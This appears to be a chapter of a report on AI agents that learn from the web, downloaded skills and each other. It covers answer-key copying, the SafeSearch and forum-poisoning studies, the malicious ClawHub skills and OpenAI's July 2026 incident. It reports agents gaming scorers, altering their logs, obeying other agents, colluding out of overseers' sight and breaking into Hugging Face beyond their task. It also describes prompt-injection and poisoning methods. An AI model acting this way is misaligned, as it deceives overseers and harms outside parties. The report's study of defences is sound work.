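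The same thing happens in programming tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to write a new feature for a public software project. The model downloaded the project's history, found the change where human programmers had added the feature, and copied their files. No explicit rule forbade this. Copying would be sensible for a programmer who just wants the feature, which is partly why an agent may do the same in a test.

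An explicit rule may help. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, told agents not to use answer keys and had another model audit more than 35,000 attempts. Some agents still received answers in the short previews that search engines show under each result, and the researchers scored those attempts zero. None of those agents had searched for an answer key, and the researchers found no evidence of deliberate answer-seeking. But they did not run the same agents without the rule, so the rule may not explain this result.

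However, models do not always respect limits on what they may read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and had used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. They were far milder than the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, but they give less reason to expect that a model will always obey limits on its sources. A shortened link could also defeat a blocklist that checks only the text of the address.

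Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Without live access, a test of web search needs a closed collection of pages, which Wang and colleagues also recommend. Whoever builds that collection has to remove the answers but keep the evidence an honest search would need.

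## Search agents and downloaded skills: learning from unreliable or hostile sources

Unlike the answer key that Claude Opus 4.6 found, much of what an agent finds on the open web is inaccurate. Some of it comes from people who want to mislead the agent or take control of it.

### Why a knowledge gap is a point of attack

An agent searches for what it doesn't know, so it usually can't check the answer against its own knowledge. Suppose the pharmacy agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a drug combination is safe. With the earlier payoffs of +10 and −10, recommending it has an expected value of −2, so the agent rightly recommends nothing. It then finds a page that calls the combination safe. If it assumes such pages are right 80% of the time, its estimate rises to 73% and it recommends the combination. But if a seller wrote the page and would have written "safe" whatever the truth, the page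 is no evidence of safety. The chance is still 40%, so the search has led the agent to make a recommendation with an expected value of −2 when it would otherwise have made none.

An attacker has the most influence on topics few others have written about, because false pages there compete with fewer accurate ones. For example, a false page about a drug approved last month may be the only one the agent finds.

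False content gives the agent a wrong belief, as in this example. Hidden instructions, or prompt injection, are text that the agent reads as information but obeys as a command, such as a line on a web page telling it to send the patient's record somewhere. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the agent only has to read the text. Harmful code does its damage when the agent or its user runs it. These threats need different defences, because a virus scanner can't detect a false sentence, and an agent that ignores every instruction on a web page may still believe the page's claims.

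### What one bad website can do

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a search for an ordinary question returns one unreliable page. The researchers wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. One case was a request for evidence that a supposed new migraine drug, "Neurozap", damaged the liver. For each question, a language model wrote a fake page, and the researchers added it to the end of the real search results. They dated the fake pages after the tested models' training data ended, so those models could not check the pages from memory.

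The tests covered 17 models from 2025 or earlier, in three kinds of agent. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 90.5% when the agent made one search using the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could make up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a deep research agent. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 making its own searches, gave an unsafe answer 4.6% of the time.

These rates do not show how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers kept only cases in which the fake page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. For prompt injection, that meant discarding about 93% of the cases they generated. The comparisons between risks and designs are more informative. Misinformation was the most effective attack overall. When GPT-5 made its own searches, it never obeyed the hidden instructions, but other kinds of bad page still misled it. Developers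 have trained models to resist commands from web pages, but similar training can't teach a model whether a new drug damages the liver.

More searching made the attack less successful. When GPT-4.1-mini could make up to nine searches and decide when to stop, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use all nine, the rate fell to 37%. Long searches led Opus 4.6 to an answer key, but they also give an agent more chances to find pages that contradict a false page. This protection has a limit, because the fake page appeared only in the first search. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a 2026 study, *Breadcrumbing*, in which an attacker could add one entry to the results of every search. The attack succeeded much more often when those entries supported one another.

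Users may not notice that anything is wrong. A language model rated the answers of agents that made their own searches slightly more helpful on average with the fake page present (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4).

Dong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with real, unaltered search results. They asked it 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, and its answer changed in 46 cases. They read those cases and found that search had mostly made the model more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments, often because it had read anecdotes or poor-quality sites. That is a small share, and Qwen3-8B is a weak model, but the changes happened without anyone trying to deceive it.

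### Thirteen words on a forum page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied attacks that add text to a page agents already read. This is easier than inserting a page into someone else's search results, which an attacker on the real web can't do. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users write the content. The same pages kept coming up for differently worded questions on a topic, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess what a user would ask.

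The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the text of one page, leaving the real page untouched. The agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs and named the invented product in 22% to 37% of their reports. How often the manipulation worked depended on the subject. When the agents saw the added text, they recommended a fake alternative to a roadside assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but a fake cryptocurrency only 0% to 30% of the time.

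After an early draft appeared, moderators of online forums about medical supplements reported that people were already trying this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues then ran one of the agents on 460 questions adapted from such forums, and in 10% of its reports it recommended a supplement that does not exist.

How much an agent relies on user-written pages depends partly on its design. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web.

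### Warnings and filters

The simplest defence is to warn the model that some websites may be unreliable, but Dong and colleagues found this largely ineffective in the SafeSearch tests. Having a second model screen the results and remove suspect pages cut attack success by roughly half, though it caught only 44% of the fake pages. The screening model, GPT-4.1-mini, was also among the models the fake pages fooled most often. It could recognise many bad sources when asked to judge them, but didn't use that ability while answering a question.

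Most of the pages it caught were fairly crude, and a careful attacker would write better ones. Zhang and colleagues tried filters that look for unnatural wording, which can catch attacks made of garbled text. But the sentences they planted were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so such a filter would have removed the honest posts first. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. The reports also cited the altered page as a source for the false recommendation.

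### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Agents can also download new abilities. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public library of skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a new kind of task. (Researchers have also tested agents that adopt code from public repositories, which a later section covers.)

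Koi (2026), a security company, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 in the ClawHub library, and 335 of them appeared to come from a single campaign. The company's post is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that belonged to one of Koi's researchers and regularly installed new skills. According to the post, Alex asked who was checking the skills, and the researcher and the agent then examined them all.

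Most of these skills looked like useful tools, such as video summarisers or trackers for cryptocurrency accounts. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, with directions for getting it. That program stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. The attackers exploited the fact that an agent or user who wants to learn a task has little basis for judging which preparations it requires.

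Other teams counted differently:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | 341 |
| Snyk | 3–5 February | 3,984 | 76 confirmed by hand |
| Antiy | 5 February | Not given | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 |

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) reported the Snyk figure in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* before they had finished reviewing the skills their scanners flagged. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports the count by Antiy, another security company. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills it counted to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi's two counts suggest that the malicious share of the library fell from about 12% to 8% while the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

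Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills. All of them contained harmful code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the hidden instructions can prepare an agent to accept code that a person would reject. They also found skills that fetch new instructions from a website on every run. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with such a skill, but its publisher can change what it does the next day. An update gate that checks a skill only at installation would miss the change.

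These counts show the listings an agent could have found if it had gone to the library to learn something. They don't measure how many victims there were, or how often an agent chose a malicious skill by itself, since users install skills too and some of the instructions were for the user to paste a command into the computer.

### What the library changed

At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub first responded by adding a reporting button and hiding any skill that more than three users had flagged. This relies on users noticing the problem, usually after they have installed the skill.

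Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would scan every published skill and rescan it daily. ClawHub would block skills rated malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and approve the rest automatically. OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain plain-language instructions for an agent to do harm without containing known malware.

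Unit 42, the research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data, and one avoided detection because its file was too large for many scanners to process. Another, called money-radar, gave financial advice. Before each answer, it made the agent download a list of products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The skill made money by biasing the advice, so it needed no malware. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and on 1 June it announced additional screening with NVIDIA.

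By late June the library had 65,175 skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the library's three scanners on the 61,990 skills that all of them had rated. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446. An agent or its user would find it hard to act on warnings about more than a third of the skills. Two people with experience in software security then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst had flagged 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, and a concern did not necessarily mean that a skill was malicious, so these figures can't be applied to the whole library.

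### Separating data from instructions

CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what hidden instructions can do rather than trying to recognise them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a form of the dual-model pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python, and that the system labels each input with its origin and applies rules to those labels whenever the program calls a tool.

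In the pharmacy, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads only the nurse's request. It writes a program that looks up the two drugs, extracts a verdict and shows it to the nurse.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the drug page and returns the verdict.
3. The system labels the verdict as coming from the web.
4. If the program tries to use that verdict in a prescription order, a rule blocks the order until a pharmacist approves it.

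If the page contains a command to send the patient's record to an outside address, the command may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send anything. It can still return a false verdict, so CaMeL offers little protection against a page that contains false information.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. The drop may be larger for an agent that learns as it works. If a drug label mentions a third medicine that the agent should also check, a fixed plan may have no step for it. Letting the planning model read the label would solve that problem but again expose the model to any attack planted in the label.

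### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three things within one session: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. An attacker who wants to steal a patient's record needs all three, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, reach the record and send it out. The pharmacy could prevent this theft by removing any one of them.

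| What the agent gives up | How it would work | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads only references the hospital has approved | It can't answer questions they don't cover |
| Private data | It searches the web for the drugs without seeing the patient's record | It can't allow for the patient's other medicines or illnesses |
| Outside action | It reads both, but a person approves its orders and web requests | The pharmacist has to spend time on approvals |

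Web requests need approval because a search can leak patient details, as in the earlier example. Hiding the words of the query may not be enough, since *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes how researchers inferred what a user had asked from just the sequence of websites the agent visited.

Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers. An agent could follow the rule and still tell the nurse that a dangerous combination is safe.

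### Recording where a belief came from

A provenance record shows where each piece of information came from. For each note in the pharmacy agent's memory, the record could list the source, its date, who could edit it, and whether it relied on another source. If the hospital later learned that someone had tampered with a page, it could use these records to find and delete every note based on that page, instead of having to distrust the whole memory.

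Provenance also helps an agent avoid counting the same evidence several times. In the first example of this section, one page that was right 80% of the time raised the estimated chance of safety from 40% to 73%. Three independent pages of that quality would raise it to 98%. If two of them had copied the first, the estimate should stay at 73%, but an agent that didn't know about the copying would raise it to 98%.

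Such records take effort to keep, and they become less exact each time an agent summarizes several sources together. They also can't show that a source is right. An agent would have flawless records for opinions it formed from honest texts, which a later section covers.

### A strict source limit in the pharmacy

If the hospital lets its agent read only official drug labels, one interaction database and the hospital's own guidelines, the agent can no longer pick up a false claim from a forum, obey a command on an unknown website or download a malicious skill. An attacker would have to tamper with one of the approved sources, which is much harder than posting a comment.

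The agent also loses access to some accurate information. It may be unable to answer if the drug is licensed only abroad, if the patient takes a herbal remedy that the database omits, or if a journal described the interaction last week. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-written sites for one research agent, the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, but the quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score isn't very sensitive to the choice of sources, and the hospital's limit is far stricter than theirs.

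Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, the drug combination had a 60% chance of being safe. If a harmful interaction counts as −100, an accurate search is still worth 5 and asking the pharmacist 4, because neither leads to a harmful recommendation. But if a planted page always convinces the agent that the combination is safe, a search that finds such a page is worth −35. If the probability of finding one is q, searching the open web is worth 5 − 40q, which is better than asking only if q is below 2.5%. With the original penalty of −10, the threshold would be 25%. A strict limit therefore makes sense for prescriptions but would be excessive for restaurant recommendations.

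The limit works only if the agent handles missing entries correctly. A database may have no record of an interaction because it never covered that pair of drugs. If the agent reports this as "no known interaction", the nurse may take it as reassurance. The agent should tell her that it found no answer in its approved sources and refer her to the pharmacist.

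## OpenAI's agents and their experiments on an unknown scorer, July 2026

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents got stuck on test tasks that had no solution. Unlike the pharmacy agent, they saw nobody to refer the problem to. They asked one another for help, then tried to find out how the test scored them. About 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, an outside company.

The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

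### Impossible tasks and a false belief

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were told that no other method would count. They were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. If the developers' estimate holds for all 898 tasks, models must have submitted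 correct flags for at least 70 impossible ones, presumably by some other method.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking in. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the specified weakness. They concluded that a model would read the record of their work and fail them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

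The paper was a poor guide because it described a different version of the test. A pharmacy agent could make the same mistake by reading the label for a different formulation of a drug.

Unlike Claude Opus 4.6, which had looked for an answer key, these agents already had their answers and wanted to know how the scorer would judge them. They came to believe that knowing the correct answer was dangerous. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in the agent's record, and they warned new agents not to look. Good's theorem on free information did not apply to the situation as they saw it, because they believed that seeing the flag would itself make them fail the task.

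### Pooling what they knew

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the software discarded the data that the weakness affected. It used an internal service that many agents shared to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

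Knowledge on the board outlasted the agent that had acquired it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, most aimed at making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer.

The agents corrected some of each other's mistakes. When one predicted the next wave of system resets from very little data, others quickly showed that it was wrong. But another agent later made a similar forecast and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, and no resets came at the predicted time.

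Nobody corrected the false belief about the scorer. The obvious test was to submit a calculated flag and see whether it passed, but submitting ended an agent's run, so the agent never learned the result.

### Experiments at the agent's own risk

METR calls tests in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others "self-risking experiments". In one series, agents tried to have details of the scoring process sent to the board after their own runs had ended. The agent that proposed this prepared an ambitious version for itself. It then estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk of ruining its task might be above 20%, and deleted the experiment minutes before submitting.

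Other agents continued. The coordinator had agents recruit volunteers that were close to the end of their budgets and so had less to lose. The attempts on 10 July all seem to have failed. Early the next day, an agent, with help from about a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

In other experiments, agents tried to disable their own target programs, hoping that an easier version would replace them. If no replacement came, the agent could not recover the original and would almost certainly fail its task. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

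On 9 July, one agent urged another to try to force a reset, even though this might permanently end the second agent's run. The second agent volunteered, announced the experiment and never reported back. Its record ends right after the announcement. Other agents soon posted warnings not to repeat the experiment. The group had lost one member, but it learned from the mistake and became much more careful about forcing resets. A lone agent could not have learned from such an irreversible mistake, because it would no longer have been running.

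### The argument that a test "saves hundreds"

One agent had promised to disable its target but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned, so there was "no scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". METR believes "oracle" meant the information the experiment would produce, though METR had to reconstruct part of the message. The first agent reasoned that the information had "high value to many" and decided to disable its target, but METR could not confirm that it did.

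This is value-of-information reasoning applied to a group. Suppose the poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and the experiment has a 10% chance of success. If success would raise the chance of passing by 5 percentage points for each of 300 other agents, the experiment adds 0.10 × 300 × 0.05 = 1.5 expected passes to the group, while the agent gives up only 0.02 of its own. By that measure, the agent should go ahead.

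The calculation leaves out the harm to people who needed the test results. An agent that passes by fooling the scorer gives them a misleading measure of the model's hacking ability. If each false pass counts as −1 for OpenAI, the 1.5 extra passes are worth −1.5. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the test. That omission mattered little when an agent risked only its own run, but a great deal when the agents turned to Hugging Face for information.

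### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

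Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR had a language model list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
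| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. It also notes that the two motives were hard to separate, since an agent might look for another run's record to find clues about the scorer.

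Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that old logs might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". The coordinator hoped to find a link between Hugging Face and the target programs, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. According to OpenAI, the work did not improve the agents' scores.

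### Scope, ethics and the absence of a warning

The agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the test. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but argued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. OpenAI quotes others that also withdrew. Some agents set narrower limits. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. When another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, a fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The agent that asked obeyed, though it had found the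 email account on a computer that agents had already broken into.

One agent could also get another to act despite its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and continued, though no person had authorized anything.

None of the agents in METR's records tried to warn a person. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. One asked itself whether it could notify someone and answered, "No user." Some agents did raise concerns on the message board, which they treated as a proper authority.

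### How far to trust the findings

METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the rest ran on an internal research model that METR could not question. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one summary did not make clear that a code change with a misleading description was malicious. METR noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but cannot rule them out.

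The records were also imperfect because the agents had tried to alter them to mislead the scorer. METR found altered entries in about 7% of them. These all looked like small tests, but METR could have missed subtler changes, so it is hard to be sure that no agent set out to deceive people.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

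### Score, training or loyalty

The wish to pass explains what the agents wanted to learn, but not fully why some sacrificed their own chances. Many of the volunteers were poisoned or nearly out of budget, so they thought they had little to lose. But one with a very large budget also agreed to end its run early for an experiment. It worried about forfeiting its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have kept even a small chance of passing.

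Loyalty to other agents fits that behaviour better. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. But some of this may have been obedience. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could have led them to treat messages from strangers as instructions.

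Training could therefore explain both the cheating and the apparent loyalty. OpenAI traced the message boards to blocked training tasks in May. One agent needed a database file it could not reach, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company had trained that model to be highly persistent.

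This seems the best of the three explanations because it accounts for the persistence and the cooperation as well as the cheating. But OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without those rewards, so nobody can say how much they contributed. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, offers some indirect support. On matched tasks, GPT-5 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when it had found an opportunity, but the two models differ in many ways besides their training rewards.

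Agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to use the board, and OpenAI found that difficult tasks could also make agents more likely to take part. Fewer of them would probably have started looking for a cheat if their tasks had been solvable.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI staff also had chances to discover what was happening. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

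OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. They may give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one.

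OpenAI has also changed its graders to give credit when a model recognises a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely, and it plans to use these graders more widely. It is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. In an evaluation created after the incident, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, which the July agents had run without, made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

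### Whether knowing the scoring rule would have helped

If OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it scored them, most of their research into the scorer would have been unnecessary. An agent that knew the scorer checked only the flag could have calculated the flag, submitted it and stopped. Telling the agents would probably have prevented most of the attack on Hugging Face, since their main motive was to learn about the scorer. But it would also have made cheating easier, and OpenAI would have received high scores that did not measure hacking ability.

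Adding the check that the agents feared would not have solved the problem either, because they already believed it existed and responded by looking for ways to fool it. *Truthgate* (2026), by contrast, gave a programming agent small tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and found that a single sentence announcing an AI or human reviewer, or just stating the rule against cheating, removed most of the cheating. Each of those tasks involved writing one function, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had days to study their supposed reviewer and hundreds of other agents to help them.

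The agents also needed an alternative with a higher expected score than cheating. Suppose an agent tries only to maximize its score, and estimates a 95% chance that its task is impossible and a 5% chance that a cheat would pass. If passing earns 1 and giving up earns 0, the agent should cheat, for an expected score of 0.05. If correctly reporting an impossible task earns 0.2, the agent should report it instead, for an expected score of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

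An agent must receive the 0.2 reward for reporting that a task is impossible only if the report is correct. Otherwise, an agent with a 15% chance of solving a hard task honestly would do better to call it impossible. If the report has to be correct, an agent that thinks the task is only 20% likely to be impossible would expect 0.04 from reporting and would keep working. But someone has to check the reports, and OpenAI did not know for certain which ExploitGym tasks were impossible.

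### A way to report an impossible task

Researchers have tested whether programming agents cheat less when they have a way to report problems. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that conflict with their instructions, so they can pass only by ignoring the instructions. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports, in its summary of the GPT-5 results, that telling the model to stop and report the conflict cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks involving a whole code repository. Cheating on the repository tasks fell to 9% when agents could ask for human intervention.

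The same paper describes a study by Gomez of eight models, which cheated in 23.6% of runs at first, in 15.0% when they had a structured way to report problems, and in 9.7% when they had a written policy against cheating. With both, the rate was 5.3%, and no agent that reported a problem also cheated. Of the reports, 99.4% were accurate. Gomez found no measurable loss of completed work, which suggests that the agents were not reporting problems to avoid difficult tasks.

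Given these results, a reporting channel would probably have stopped some of OpenAI's agents early. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task, and in May an agent had asked for a missing file that a person might have supplied. But the July agents were more persistent than those in ordinary tests and could encourage one another to continue. They also spent days trying to get around clear instructions about the permitted method. *CheatBench* likewise found that reminders not to cheat often helped but were not reliable.

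A channel that relies on agents to come forward may also miss many problems. The agent in *Truthgate* almost never admitted cheating unless someone asked, but asking it exposed every case that arose naturally. When each agent submits its work, OpenAI could ask whether it completed the task by the permitted method and whether doing so was possible.

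## Reading, research and drift in beliefs and goals

OpenAI's agents spent days studying the scorer, and many ended up doing work that had little to do with their original tasks. Learning can also change an agent that breaks no rules and reads only honest sources.

Suppose the pharmacy agent reads about the migraine drug and learns that its interaction with the antidepressant depends on the dose. The agent's beliefs are now more accurate. Most of the articles also argue that doctors undertreat migraine, and the agent comes to think that the hospital's rules are too cautious. This is a change of opinion, because facts alone don't settle how cautious the rules should be. If the agent then puts migraine relief ahead of avoiding dangerous combinations, its goal has drifted, because the hospital did not ask for that change.

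In the value-of-information calculation, a better belief changes the probabilities, b(θ), while goal drift changes the utilities, U(a, θ). A changed opinion can involve both. The hospital wants better probabilities because they lead to better choices, but it cannot tell from the agent's advice alone whether the probabilities or the utilities have changed. In an earlier example, a drug combination had a 40% chance of being safe, so the agent recommended nothing. If new evidence raised that chance to 58%, recommending the combination would be worth 1.6. The nurse would get the same recommendation, also valued at 1.6, if the chance stayed at 40% but the agent now counted a harmful interaction as −4 instead of −10.

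Research meant to improve an agent's beliefs can also change what it pursues. A text that the agent reads for facts may also contain arguments, which stay in its context and can influence its answers to other questions. The agent can also spend so long on a research subgoal that it fails to return to its original task. Finally, what it learns can undermine the concepts that define its goal.

### When knowledge replaces the concepts in a goal

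*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent's model of the world defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Nobody has changed the goal, but the agent can no longer use it to judge which states are good.

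The pharmacy agent could have the same problem. Suppose the hospital tells it never to recommend a "dangerous" combination, and its reference book lists every pair of drugs as either safe or dangerous. The agent then learns that the risk rises gradually with the dose and depends on how fast the patient's liver breaks the drugs down. A pair might harm one patient in 20 or one in 20,000. The agent now has to decide how much risk counts as dangerous, and it can't work out from these medical facts where the hospital would set the limit.

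De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. For each state s in the new model, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old model. The new utility is then the average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o).

With a good φ, the agent can use either model in place of the other. If it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. Both models should also predict nearly the same observations.

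De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The best translation matched each end with the same end in the old model, so the right-hand square kept a utility of 1 and the others stayed at 0. It treated the new middle square as about equally likely to be the old second or third square. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third square, the same translation would have given a utility of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the middle one, a value nobody would have chosen.

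De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Designers could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which keep their meaning when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may manipulate them, as the reward-seeking agent with the delusion box would.

A language-model agent usually has no separate translation step that anyone could inspect. It interprets the word "dangerous" based on whatever else is in its context. The pharmacy agent could at least ask the hospital how much risk it will accept.

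### Opinions before and after reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether reading changes a model's opinions. They first asked six models to support or oppose 51 political proposals, such as stricter gun control. They also set tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a political stance. In one, the model had to approve or deny entry to a traveller with missing documents, and another model judged which position on immigration the decision implied.

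Each model then read or researched a text. The 14 texts, half conservative and half progressive, included Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. For the reading test, the researchers put up to 80,000 words of the text into the model's context and asked for a summary. For the research test, they gave the model only the title and had it find sources on the web. They then repeated the original questions and tasks. The table gives the share of answers or choices that changed.

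| Model | Statements after reading | Statements after research | Tool choices after reading | Tool choices after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
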